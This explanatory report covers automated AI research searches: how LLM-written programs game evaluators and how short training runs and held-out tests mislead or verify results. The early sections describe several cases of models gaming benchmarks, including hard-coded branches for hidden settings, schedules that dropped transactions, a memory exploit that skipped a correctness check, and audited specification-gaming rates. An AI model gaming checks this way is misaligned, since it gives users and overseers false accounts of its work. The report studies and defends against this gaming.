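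### Choosing hidden settings that can't be guessed

The most important of Gallego's six design rules concerns the choice of the hidden setting. If the setting comes from a short public list, a model can write code for every value on the list from memory, and the test measures knowledge of published standards more than general performance. The moduli in published encryption standards form such a list, which includes 3329, 8380417 and 12289. Keeping the choice secret doesn't help much. After Gallego removed the leak from one task, GPT-5.5 still wrote code for the hidden width of 32 bytes, a standard size in a published signature scheme.

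If the hidden problem size is drawn at random from 100,000 equally likely values, a kernel with special branches for ten sizes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including the right one. Gallego proves more generally that such branches can inflate a score less as the most likely hidden value becomes less likely. Even a fixed size can expose such branches if it isn't an obvious choice. In the magnet task, GPT-5.5 wrote special code for grids of 256, 1,024 and 2,048, and the hidden grid of 1,536 exposed it because 1,536 is not a power of two.

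The proof covers only programs that test for particular values. It doesn't cover a program with a branch for "sizes below 1,000", which can work without guessing the exact hidden size, or a kernel that assumes evenly spread data, which needs no branch at all. The hidden test must also change other things to catch such programs, such as the distribution of the data or how heavily the program uses a shared routine. Gallego used one hidden setting per task, so a kernel that passed could still fail on a second one.

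The other five rules are quicker to state.

- Check task descriptions for leaks before the search starts.
- Don't rely on written prohibitions. The sumcheck description banned fixing the settings in the code as constants, and the winning kernel complied by reading *d* while running and then branching on it.
- Search the winning code for branches that test setting values. This is cheap and finds every explicit branch, but it would have missed the carry-less multiplication kernel.
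- Measure speed on the hidden setting as well as correctness. Eight of the nine grade A kernels gave correct output there while running slower than the starting kernel.
- Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate, because a bare rate mixes overfitting with lack of room and counts leaked passes as successes.

### A scheduler that skipped 99 transactions in 100

None of Gallego's 16 failures involved a mistake in how the evaluator computed the score. In September 2026, IBM researchers reported a case that did, in *Evolution or Illusion?*. Their searches used GPT-5 mini to write programs that put 100 database transactions in an order that finishes quickly. The score depends on the makespan, the time until the last transaction finishes:

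score = 1,000,000 / (1 + makespan)

The evaluator checked that the returned list was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it contained all 100. A program could score higher by dropping transactions and finishing sooner. The researchers ran three search methods forty times each. The best program from each method produced these results on three workloads of 100 transactions:

| Search method | Best score | Makespan | Transactions scheduled |
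|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99, and it scored more than four times as high as any earlier result. A jump that large is obviously suspicious. OpenEvolve's program may be more worrying, because its smaller gain could easily be mistaken for progress. It dropped about 45 transactions from one workload and scored 13% above the best complete schedule.

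Re-validation and fresh data don't catch this exploit, because it works on any workload. The evaluator drew a random workload each time it scored a program, and the researchers rescored the best program from every search to remove noise, but the exploit still passed. A line of code that checks that every transaction appears exactly once can detect it.

The large number of searches made the flaw likely to surface. Two of AdaEvolve's forty searches found the one-transaction trick. If each search has a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that at least one of *k* searches does is

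1 − 0.95^k

The chance that at least one search finds the exploit is 5% for one search, 14% for three, 40% for ten and 87% for forty. Finding it once is enough for it to be selected, because it outscores every complete schedule and the researchers keep the highest score. An exploit can raise the best score fourfold in one step, whereas luck inflates it only gradually as a search grows.

The exploit also distorts averages. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per search, at 4,766, ahead of 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both exploiting programs scored about 21,277, its other 38 searches averaged about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

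The researchers kept these programs in their results so the scores would stay comparable with earlier work, and they explained the flaw in an appendix. They argue that a large search also tests the benchmark. This works only if someone reads the winning program. Earlier papers that ran only one to three searches per method could easily have used the same evaluator without encountering the problem.

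### An early case: the AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI had a similar experience in February 2025 with a system that translated operations from PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels and then evolved them for speed. The project page for *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speedups of up to 381 times for one operation and 147 times for another. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public set of 250 operations.

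A Twitter user then tested the kernels and found that the system had been cheating the evaluator. Lange and colleagues acknowledge in the paper that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. In a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025), the company apologised and said that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks.

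KernelBench's evaluator made one such exploit possible by running the reference program before the candidate, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). A candidate could pick up the reference program's answer instead of computing its own, which was very fast and passed the evaluator's correctness test.

In Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13. Without the tasks that had known flaws, the average was 1.49, so about three quarters of the apparent gain disappeared. Some of the lost gain may have been real, because dropping a task removes its real speedups along with the fake ones. But some kernels falsely appeared to run 50 to 120 times as fast, and a few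 such values can greatly raise an average while barely changing a median.

In some of the flawed tasks, the output hardly changed between inputs, so a kernel could skip much of the work and still pass. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration. Sakana's replacement benchmark uses several configurations and starting states, which guards against some exploits and against kernels that detect their settings.

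### How often audits find gaming

One exploit shows that an evaluator can fail, but not how often agents exploit such failures. *DeltaML-Bench* (Moukpe, Aryal and Kenney, August 2026) reports rates. Its agents used two models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, and had to improve a published result in each of 48 machine-learning research repositories. Each agent made either four attempts of up to six hours or two of up to twelve.

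An audit looked for specification gaming, meaning attempts to raise the score without doing the intended work. It searched the code for hard-coded results, checked that saved models and training logs existed and that the loss had fallen, and had a language model grade the record of each run.

With a standard agent framework called Modular, the audit flagged 33.3% of Claude Sonnet 4's six-hour runs and 47.9% of its twelve-hour runs. The figures for GPT-5 were 10.9% and 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 beat the published result in only 22.9% of its twelve-hour runs, less than half the share that the audit flagged. Without the audit, the measured success rate for the same work could have been much higher.

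The rise from 33.3% to 47.9% is weak evidence that longer runs encourage gaming, because Claude Sonnet 4 hardly used the extra time. Its average run lasted 1.2 hours under the six-hour limit and 1.6 hours under the twelve-hour one. Moukpe and colleagues don't claim that the longer limit caused the increase. They also didn't measure how often the audit flags runs that didn't game the benchmark or misses runs that did, so the rates are best read as the share of runs that looked suspicious.

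Moukpe and colleagues' own framework, ARG, explores a tree of possible solutions. The audit flagged none of its runs with either model. Zero flags in one model's 192 six-hour runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, assuming the audit catches everything. Moukpe and colleagues did not remove parts of ARG to find out which ones made the difference, and they warn against treating the result as a general guarantee.

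### Whether intent matters

Gallego's prompts called for code that would work for any setting, and nobody told the models to game the benchmark. Gallego concludes that selection pressure alone was enough to make them do so, since the score covered only the three measured settings.

The experiment supports the slightly narrower claim that gaming can occur without an instruction to game. Selection can only keep what a model proposes, and some of the proposals were openly aimed at the benchmark. GPT-5.5's explanation for one branch was "since the benchmark sizes are already known". Gallego didn't examine kernels written without any selection, so the results don't show how much of the gaming came from the loop and how much from a model's tendency to tune for whatever sizes it sees. *DeltaML-Bench* adds a complication, since the framework with more search was the one in which the audit found no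 gaming.

Whether a program was fitted to the benchmark deliberately or by accident makes no difference to measurement. The sumcheck kernel, which had a deliberate branch, and the carry-less multiplication kernel, whose author never mentioned the hidden mode, both lost their gains on the same hidden test. The accidental case was the worse of the two, and an audit for signs of intent alone, such as a remark about the benchmark in the model's reasoning, would have missed it.

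Intent matters more for prevention. A clear instruction might stop a model from typing in a false accuracy figure, which is hard to do by accident. It can't stop a model from neglecting a setting it never considered, but if that setting were also measured, neglecting it would lower the score.

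## Short training runs as a stand-in for full ones

An evaluator can usually time a kernel at the size its users will run, in less than a second. But measuring how well a training recipe works requires a full training run, which takes hours for a hobby project and weeks for a large model. Most searches therefore train a small model for a few minutes and use its loss to predict how the recipe would do in a full run. This score is called short-run fitness.

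Short runs save a lot of time. Karpathy also maintains nanochat, a public project for training small language models cheaply. Its *Leaderboard* tracks the "time to GPT-2", which is how long eight H100 graphics processors need to train a model that beats OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. In early March 2026 the record was 2.02 hours. That month, Fortune (2026) reported that Karpathy's agent had run 700 experiments in two days. At 2.02 hours each, 700 full runs would have taken 59 days.

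A short run can stand in for a full one if the recipe that performs best after five minutes also performs best at full length. It doesn't have to predict the full run's loss, and the five-minute model can be far worse than the finished one.

### Rank correlation

Rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. The usual version is Spearman's. Rank the n candidates by short-run score and again by full-run score, and let dᵢ be the difference between candidate i's two ranks. Then

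ρ = 1 − 6 × Σdᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

A search can make a bad choice even when ρ is high, because it uses only the top of the list. Suppose short runs rank 100 candidates perfectly except that they reverse the top ten. The squared rank differences add up to 330, so ρ = 0.998, yet the search picks the tenth-best candidate.

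Short runs rarely rank candidates in exactly the reverse order of full runs, but the two rankings usually agree less among the top candidates. The best candidates have similar scores, so small differences between short and full runs can reorder them. If both scores are normally distributed with a Pearson correlation of 0.9 across all candidates, the correlation among the top 1% by short-run score is only about 0.54. Plainly broken candidates raise the overall correlation further because they rank last at any run length.

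*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) searched for ways of choosing fine-tuning data by scoring them on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then tested seven of the resulting recipes on a model with 7 billion. Between the two models' results, ρ is 0.82 over all seven recipes and 0.60 over the small model's top five. The recipe that ranked first on the small model came second on the large one, only 0.02 points behind the best. The recipe that ranked third on the small model beat the fourth by 2.8 points there but lost to it by 2.5 points on the large model.

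Choosing candidates by short-run score also brings back a form of the winner's curse, because the top candidates tend to have advantages that exist only in short runs. Rerunning them with new random seeds doesn't help, because an advantage specific to five-minute runs will reappear in each five-minute rerun.

### Two loss curves that cross

Training loss often falls roughly as a power of training time towards a floor. Let t be time in units of five minutes, and suppose that

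baseline loss = 3.00 + 1.00 × t^(−0.3)

candidate loss = 3.05 + 0.80 × t^(−0.3)

The candidate has less to gain from training, but its floor is higher.

| Training time | Baseline | Candidate | Candidate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4.000 | 3.850 | 0.150 |
| 1 hour | 3.475 | 3.430 | 0.045 |
| 8.5 hours | 3.250 | 3.250 | 0 |
| 24 hours | 3.183 | 3.196 | −0.013 |
| 1 week | 3.102 | 3.132 | −0.030 |

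The curves meet when 0.20 × t^(−0.3) = 0.05, so t^0.3 = 4 and t ≈ 102, or about 8.5 hours. The candidate is worse from then on, and its deficit approaches 0.05.

A search that uses five-minute runs would accept this candidate because its lead of 0.15 is large, and repeating the run a hundred times would only confirm that lead. The opposite mistake, discarding the better recipe, is harder to notice. It would have happened in the first round if the search had started from the recipe with the higher floor and the model had proposed the other one.

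### What short runs reward

Some kinds of change look better in short runs than in full ones, for reasons researchers understand fairly well. The clearest case is the learning rate, which sets how far the optimizer moves the model's weights at each step. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) first described the problem, which they called short-horizon bias, in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*.

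They compare training to a descent into a long valley with steep sides and a gently sloping floor. Each step uses a random batch of data, so noise keeps throwing the weights from side to side. Lowering the learning rate damps this motion, so the loss drops at once. But it also slows progress along the floor, where most of the long-run improvement lies.

With only one direction to worry about, there is no conflict. The best learning rate is

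A / (h(A + σ²))

where A is the expected squared distance from the minimum, h is the curvature and σ² is the noise. The rate should fall as the weights get close enough for noise to dominate, and Wu and colleagues prove that choosing it one step at a time is optimal for a run of any length. The conflict appears when many directions share one learning rate. The steep directions get down to the noise first and have the most influence on the next step's loss, so a short-sighted rule cuts the rate for every direction while the gentle ones are still far from the minimum.

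Wu and colleagues compared three ways of setting the learning rate and momentum on a noisy test problem with 1,000 directions and 250 steps. Choosing them at each step to minimise the loss after the next step gave a final loss of 63.86, the best fixed values gave 42.19, and a schedule optimised for the whole run gave 4.25. The optimised schedule kept the learning rate high for about 50 steps, during which the loss in the steep directions hardly fell, and then began to lower the rate. When they removed the noise, the schedule that looked only one step ahead matched the optimised one.

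They also fitted schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using runs of between 100 and 20,000 steps. The exponent controlling the speed of decay differed by more than a factor of 100 between the shortest and longest runs. After 20,000 steps, training loss was over 1,000 times as high with the schedule fitted to 100 steps as with the one fitted to 20,000, though the difference in classification errors was smaller.

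Autoresearch scores a model at the end of a complete five-minute run, so an edit can't score well just by lowering the loss at the next step. This makes the bias milder, but the search still optimises for performance after five minutes. Fixing the learning-rate schedule wouldn't remove the bias, because an optimiser can contain its own decay. Wu and colleagues give the example of Adagrad, which divides each update by a quantity that keeps growing during training.

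Short runs also favour small models. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform for testing changes to model architecture, defines the training budget as C = M × D, where M is the computation per token and D is the number of tokens. With C fixed, doubling M halves D. A large model trained for five minutes processes so little text that a small one can beat it, even if the large one would be far better after a day.

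Short runs also favor small batches, which allow more steps in the same time. One edit that survived an autoresearch session of 83 experiments halved the batch from 524,000 tokens to 262,000. It is labeled "more steps" in a chart from Karpathy's repository, reproduced by Garry's List. Larger runs favor larger batches. Karpathy found that a nanochat model of depth 26 did better with a batch of a million tokens than with the roughly half a million that had been tuned on a model of depth 12.

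In fits by Wang and colleagues, the best batch size for one of their two baseline architectures grows as D^0.485 and the best learning rate falls as D^(−0.152), where D is the number of training tokens. These fits suggest that, at a fixed model size, training on 100 times as many tokens calls for a batch about nine times as large and about half the learning rate. Many of the edits a search accepts change constants like these, so a search that works correctly can still choose a value that is right for the short run but wrong for the long one.

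Short runs understate the benefits of regularisation, which tend to come late. Methods such as weight decay, which continually shrinks the model's weights, can stop a model from memorising its training data. A model that sees each text at most once has little chance to memorise anything, so removing regularisation may not hurt its performance during the search.

### Searched recipes on larger models

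Karpathy's result is the best-known case of transfer. His agent tried 700 edits on a nanochat model of depth 12 and kept 20. Karpathy then applied those 20 together to a model of depth 24, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The gain is well supported at that size. Five runs of the new recipe averaged 0.2690 on CORE, above the threshold of 0.2565. Seven runs of the previous record averaged 0.2571, and three missed the threshold. Their scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677. The new runs also used fewer training tokens per parameter, 8.7 instead of 9.5. If the edits left the model's size unchanged, that 8% reduction explains most of the 11%.

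The leaderboard reports the combined effect of all 20 edits, so it doesn't show how many still help at depth 24. A few strong edits could account for the improvement while several others do nothing or even do harm. To find out, Karpathy would have to remove the edits one at a time on the larger model. The depth-24 model is also still small and trains in under two hours.

A second round cut the time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, Karpathy said on Hacker News (achierius and karpathy, 2026). This time the accepted changes included new architecture code as well as retuned constants. Karpathy had told the agent to look for ideas in modded-nanoGPT, a project where people compete to speed up training, so the round is better evidence that the search can select and adapt ideas than that it can invent them.

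Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Auto-Research Arena*. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra edited the autoresearch script, with ten minutes of training per candidate. They searched for programs that got below 1.05 bits per byte with the least time, the fewest tokens or the fewest optimizer updates. The researchers then took two programs from each kind of search and retrained them for an hour, with no further changes, alongside the unmodified reference script.

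| What the search minimised | Search system | Lead over the reference lasted until | Bits per byte after 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reference) | None | | 0.9295 |
| Training time | Sequential search | About 44 minutes | 0.9662 |
| Training time | AutoScientists | About 46 minutes | 0.9647 |
| Training tokens | GEAR | About 51 minutes | 0.9478 |
| Training tokens | Sequential search | About 42 minutes | 0.9765 |
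| Optimizer updates | AutoScientists | Not given | 0.9409 |
| Optimizer updates | Sequential search | Not given | 0.9365 |

All six programs were worse than the reference after an hour. Chen, Ge and colleagues emphasise that the leads lasted four to five times as long as the search runs. GEAR's program, for instance, reached 0.9593 after 30 minutes, while the reference took about 47.6 minutes to get there.

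They trace the later losses to learning-rate schedules written for short runs. In the AutoScientists program for training time, the learning rate reached zero at around 24 minutes. The program scored 0.9647 after both 30 and 60 minutes, so the second half hour of training had no effect.

The early leads may also be overstated. If the reference's schedule stretched to fill the hour, as autoresearch's does by default, then at 30 minutes the reference still had a high learning rate and had not yet had the drop in loss that comes when the rate falls. A fairer test of a 30-minute program would give the reference a 30-minute schedule too. On the other hand, the searches did not select programs for the lowest loss after an hour, which is what the final column measures.

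The short runs also used less data. The reference processed 399 million tokens in ten minutes, from a pool of 631 million, so the short runs ended before completing one pass through the data. An hour at the same speed would go through that pool almost four times, so regularisation could start to matter.

The ideas in the programs did better than the programs themselves. Chen, Ge and colleagues gave an agent a library of the discoveries and had it search again, this time for the lowest loss after an hour of training. The resulting program reached a loss of 0.9112, compared with 0.9295 for the reference, with the same number of parameters. The agent had adapted and simplified the ideas instead of pasting in the old code. No search had been done on the reference, so the improvement could have come from the library, from searching with hour-long runs, or from both.

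Rules for selecting training data also appear to transfer. *AutoData* (2026) used a few hundred search steps on a small GPT-2 model to find rules for choosing pretraining documents, and these rules beat human-designed methods across several model sizes. Such rules may transfer more easily than optimizer settings because they contain no step counts or learning rates that could be wrong for a full run, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

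### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

Lion has the longest record of any training method found this way. Chen, Liang and colleagues found it at Google without a language model (*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, 2023). They started from the code of AdamW, the standard optimizer for large models, and randomly inserted, deleted or altered one statement at a time.

Each candidate trained a small model for at most 20 minutes on one TPU chip, Google's processor for machine learning. The intended uses could be more than 10,000 times as large. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because many were equivalent to earlier ones.

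The gap in scale caused a problem that the researchers call meta-overfitting, in which the short-run score kept rising while performance on a task about 500 times as large began to fall. This started 15% of the way through one search and 90% of the way through another. Half of 50 searches meta-overfitted early. Searches that meta-overfitted later tended to produce programs that generalised better.

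The researchers filtered promising programs in stages, testing them first on a task ten times as large as the search task, then testing those that beat the baseline on one 100 times as large. They then simplified the chosen program by hand, removing steps such as an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine that made no difference to quality. The resulting program, Lion, fits in a few lines. It blends the current gradient with a running average of past ones, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every weight by the same amount. Lion uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average instead of two.

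In the original results, Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one type of image model by up to 2% and cut the compute for some vision pretraining by up to a factor of five. In language modelling, it was up to twice as fast as AdamW on two academic datasets, and the speedup grew with model size. Much larger runs, with up to 7.5 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, compared Lion with Adafactor, another memory-saving optimizer. They showed no difference in perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, but Lion's models did better on the average of 21 language-understanding tasks, by 0.7 points at 1.1 billion parameters and 0.4 at 7.5 billion.

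Later tests gave less support to the claim that Lion is faster. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that Lion performed about as well as a well-tuned AdamW on language models. It was at most 5% slower and sometimes slightly better, but its disadvantage widened as models grew. They did not test the vision results, so their findings don't contradict those, and Lion still saves memory. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) uses Lion to argue that optimizers discovered on small tasks need especially careful validation across model sizes.

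### New optimizers after fair tuning

Most of the eleven optimizers that Wen and colleagues compared were designed by people, but the papers introducing them relied on similar evidence from small models and baselines with little tuning. Many of those papers claimed that their optimizer was 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer separately, one setting at a time, until no change lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They did this for models of 130 to 520 million parameters and extrapolated the settings to 1.2 billion. To measure an optimizer's speedup, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against the amount of training data, then calculated how much data AdamW would need to match that optimizer's loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens to match the loss another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

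No speedup exceeded 1.4 times. The best optimizers, which treat each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers, were about 1.3 to 1.4 times faster on small models but only about 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size they no longer improved results on downstream tests. Wen and colleagues extrapolated that one of them, Muon, would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, given the usual 20 tokens per parameter. However, that prediction is based on only 16 runs, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

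Tuning explains much of the gap between the claims and the measurements. Several papers used a recipe from GPT-3 as their AdamW baseline. Changing only its learning rate made training of a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, a speedup as large as most of those claimed. Using the same settings for every optimizer is also unfair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1.

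The ranking of the optimizers also depended on the length of the run. Muon was the best with one to four times the usual amount of data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times. Loss curves could cross several times during training as the learning rate fell, and a change to the weight decay could make the loss fall faster at first and then plateau.

Another study from the same period, by Semenov and colleagues, ranked some of these optimizers differently and put Muon behind two others. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to batch size, because the other study's most thoroughly tuned runs used batches of 100,000 tokens or fewer, while their own used at least 400,000. If that is right, a search on one graphics processor, which favours small batches, could rate an optimizer differently from how a company training on thousands of processors would.

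### Making short runs more trustworthy

Testing at several run lengths can reveal a shrinking lead. In the crossing example, runs of 5, 10 and 20 minutes give leads of 0.150, 0.112 and 0.082. The second drop is 0.81 times the first. If each further doubling of run length shrinks the drop by the same factor, the candidate will end up 0.05 behind, which is correct. With two runs at each length, the test takes 70 minutes in total and predicts a crossing more than eight hours away.

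However, this prediction is sensitive to noise. If noise raised the last lead from 0.082 to 0.087, the same calculation would put the candidate 0.03 ahead in the long run. Measuring small gaps reliably takes more rungs, longer runs or several seeds. Each rung should also be a separate run that completes its own learning-rate schedule, because rankings can reverse while the rate is falling. Wang and colleagues compare only final checkpoints for this reason.

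Their platform turns the ladder into a standard test. A proposed architecture and its baseline each train at five budgets, from 10^18 to 10^20 arithmetic operations. In the simplest version of the test, they fit a curve to each set of losses:

L(C) = L∞ + αC^(−γ)

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and α and γ describe how quickly the rest falls as compute increases. The crossing example has this form, with L∞ values of 3.00 and 3.05. Running all five budgets takes only 44% more compute than running the largest alone. A proposal that does well at these budgets must then also do well in models with 1 billion parameters trained on about 150 billion tokens, a test that takes roughly nine times as much compute as the largest budget.

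The fitted laws for the two baseline architectures reproduce the measured losses with an average error of about 0.25%. At a loss of 3, that is 0.0075, which is small enough to be useful but more than half of the 0.013 gap between the two recipes in the example after 24 hours. The simplest version reuses the baseline's learning rate and batch size, which saves compute but can underestimate a proposal that needs different ones. Wang and colleagues also offer two versions that search over more settings.

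Schedules written as fractions of the run, such as "lower the learning rate over the last 20% of training", avoid the most obvious failures because they can be applied at any length. An instruction like "reach zero at 24 minutes" suits only one run length, and searches for reinforcement-learning algorithms have produced programs with hard-coded step counts. An evaluator can catch such constants with one extra run of the winning program at double the length. A fraction can still be wrong for long runs. One of autoresearch's accepted edits extended the final cooldown from 0.5 to 0.7 of the run, and 0.7 may not be best for a week of training.

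Batch size and learning rate don't scale as fractions, so they need a separate rule. After finding that the best batch size was larger for larger models, Karpathy added a formula to nanochat that sets batch size from the model's depth. The leaderboard now accepts only changes that should work at other depths.

Before starting a search, researchers can also check whether the short run ranks existing methods in their known full-scale order, as MLS-Bench does when it shrinks a task. The check needs a reasonable number of methods, because a random ordering would match one time in six with three methods but only one time in 120 with five. The methods should also be close in quality, since a short run that separates good methods from terrible ones may still misrank the good ones.

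Passing the check doesn't guarantee much about the search's candidates, because the rank correlation between short and full runs is likely to be lower for them than for the known methods. The known methods weren't chosen for their five-minute scores, but the search's candidates are, so the search will find advantages specific to short runs if they exist. Estimating the correlation directly requires full runs of a sample of the search's own candidates, including some that it rejected.

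### The case for a cheap filter

Defenders of short runs can still prefer them despite these problems, because full runs would let a search test very few ideas. A single search for Lion ran 20,000 to 30,000 programs. With the same compute, Google could have trained two or three models at 10,000 times the scale of the search task, which is too few to discover anything by trial and error.

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, report how much compute short runs saved in a language-model search over reinforcement-learning algorithms. All candidates train for 50,000 steps with one seed. The promising ones go on to 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the final five to a million steps with three. Per program, counting all seeds, the first stage uses a sixtieth of the training steps of the last. The whole process took about 87 GPU-hours for 230 programs, against an estimated 1,330 for testing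 every program in full. Because that full test wasn't run, it isn't known whether the filter discarded a program better than the one the search found.

A simple model shows when filtering candidates with short runs helps. Suppose a team has enough compute for ten full runs, a short run uses a hundredth as much compute as a full one, and full-run quality is normally distributed across candidates. The table gives the expected full-run quality of the final choice, in standard deviations above the average candidate. The correlation in the table is between short-run and full-run scores.

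| Correlation | Ten full runs, keep the best | 1,000 short runs, keep the winner | 500 short runs, then the top five in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 |

Even at a correlation of 0.2, filtering with short runs works slightly better than using all the compute for full runs, provided that the candidates it selects then get full runs. Without those final runs, the same filter does much worse than ten full runs. At a correlation of 0.5, the five full runs at the end help far more than the 500 extra short runs they replace.

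The best run length depends on the goal of the search. In one search, Chen, Ge and colleagues looked for the smallest model that met a loose quality limit. They kept the total at 20 GPU-hours and varied the training time per candidate from 20 minutes, which allows 60 candidates, to 100 minutes, which allows 12. The 20-minute runs found the smallest model, while the longer runs produced larger models with lower loss.

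The calculation in the table assumes that the filter's errors are independent, but the top five programs from one search may share an ancestor, and all five may score well in short runs because they decay the learning rate too fast. All five would then fail the full test, so it makes sense to choose finalists that differ in what they changed, even if some have slightly lower short-run scores.

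## Testing improvements on tasks the search never saw

A full-length run can show that a training recipe works on the problem where the search found it, but most people who adopt the recipe will use it on other problems. Researchers have to run it on held-out tasks to learn how well it works on those. Gallego's test of winning kernels on hidden settings was a mild version of this, because each kernel still performed the same task. In that test, 37 of 53 kernels kept a gain.

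### Setting up the test

Most decisions about held-out testing come before the search starts. A researcher who has read the winning program can guess where it will work, and that guess can influence even an honest researcher's choice of tasks. Listing the tasks in advance and publishing every result on them prevents this.

How far the held-out tasks should differ from the search task depends on the claim, because a method can carry over to new tasks from the same collection and still fail when the format changes. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Anthropic, August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small open models. For each of ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document),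 the agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more hidden. How much the hidden benchmark differed from the others varied by problem. For power seeking, it was a set of new games from a collection that the search also used. For hallucination, it was a different dataset, and for prompt injection, it involved an agent using tools instead of a model answering a prompt.

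The held-out tasks also need to leave room for improvement. Chen and colleagues included a benchmark only if it had at least 25 items to grade and the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9 on it. They set the lower limit because a score near zero may mean that the model lacks the ability altogether, which better-behaved training would not fix.

Once the search ends, the researchers freeze the program, including its constants. They may instead retune a few settings for each held-out task, which tests the idea behind the program rather than the program itself. The baseline then needs the same amount of retuning.

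Finally, researchers score the program on the held-out tasks once. If they score five programs on those tasks and keep the best, the tasks have become a selection set. Chen and colleagues used their hidden benchmarks to decide which leading method would go on to further tests, so they treat a later behavioural audit as the real test of the chosen method.

### Why more seeds can't replace more tasks

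A program helps more on some tasks than on others. Let b be the standard deviation of its true gain across tasks, and s the noise in one measured gain. With T tasks and n runs on each, the average gain has a standard error of

√(b²/T + s²/(Tn))

Extra runs on the same tasks reduce only the term that contains s. Suppose b is 10 points, s is 4 points and the budget is 40 runs. Two tasks with 20 runs each give a standard error of 7.1 points, while 20 tasks with two runs each give 2.3 points. The formula assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the tasks the claim covers, which is rarely exactly true of a benchmark.

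*EliteTable*, from October 2026, shows that a lot of data can cover few tasks. It used the open model gpt-oss-120b to write programs that control simulated machines, running ten searches on each of six tasks. Each search scored programs on ten episodes and then tested its winners on 100 new ones. In a car-racing task, the median score on new episodes rose from 207 for first-generation winners to 692 for final ones, and all ten searches improved. If improvements and declines were equally likely, all ten searches would change in the same direction only about once in 500 tries, so this is strong evidence of improvement in car racing, but it is not evidence about other tasks.

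Results differed on the other tasks. On Acrobot, search scores rose, but six of the ten searches did worse on new episodes. On CartPole, the first generation already had the maximum score, leaving no room for improvement. The sixty searches therefore provide evidence from only six tasks, including CartPole. The new episodes came from the same tasks as the searches, so in this report's terms they were held-out tests rather than held-out tasks.

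### Counting wins across simulated robots

Li and colleagues ran four winning programs from RLDiscover, their October 2026 search over reinforcement-learning algorithms, on nine held-out tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move. They have not yet named the language model they used. All four programs modify SAC, a standard learning algorithm. The scores below are average returns, scaled so that 1 is roughly the best expected on the task, and the changes are measured against the researchers' own unmodified SAC.

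| Task used in the search | Change on that task | Other tasks improved | Average change on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | +0.056 | 7 of 8 | +0.157 |
| Walker-walk | +0.292 | 7 of 8 | +0.097 |
| Quadruped | +0.006 | 6 of 8 | +0.083 |
| Walker2d | +0.113 | 2 of 8 | −0.134 |

A program's gain on the task used in the search is a poor guide to its gain on other tasks. The program found on the quadruped task barely improved that task, where the baseline already scored 0.932, but helped on six others. The program found on Walker2d did well there but reduced the quadruped score from 0.932 to about 0.26, which Li and colleagues attribute to its hard-coded step thresholds. A later search replaced it with a program that does better on Walker2d, but nobody has reported how well the replacement works on other tasks.

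If a program had an even chance of beating the baseline on each task, it would win at least seven of eight with probability

(8 + 1) / 2⁸ = 9/256 ≈ 3.5%

But the Humanoid program is the best of four, so its result alone is weak evidence. The chance that at least one of four such programs wins seven or more is 1 − (1 − 9/256)⁴, or about 13%. Two programs reached seven, and the chance that at least two would do so is only about 0.7% if the four results are independent.

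The results aren't independent, because all four programs were compared with the same baseline scores. Each baseline is an average of three runs, and an unlucky average on one task would make every program look better there. The tasks also overlap. They include three versions of a two-legged walker and two of a cheetah, so the eight tasks used to test the Humanoid program contain about five distinct bodies.

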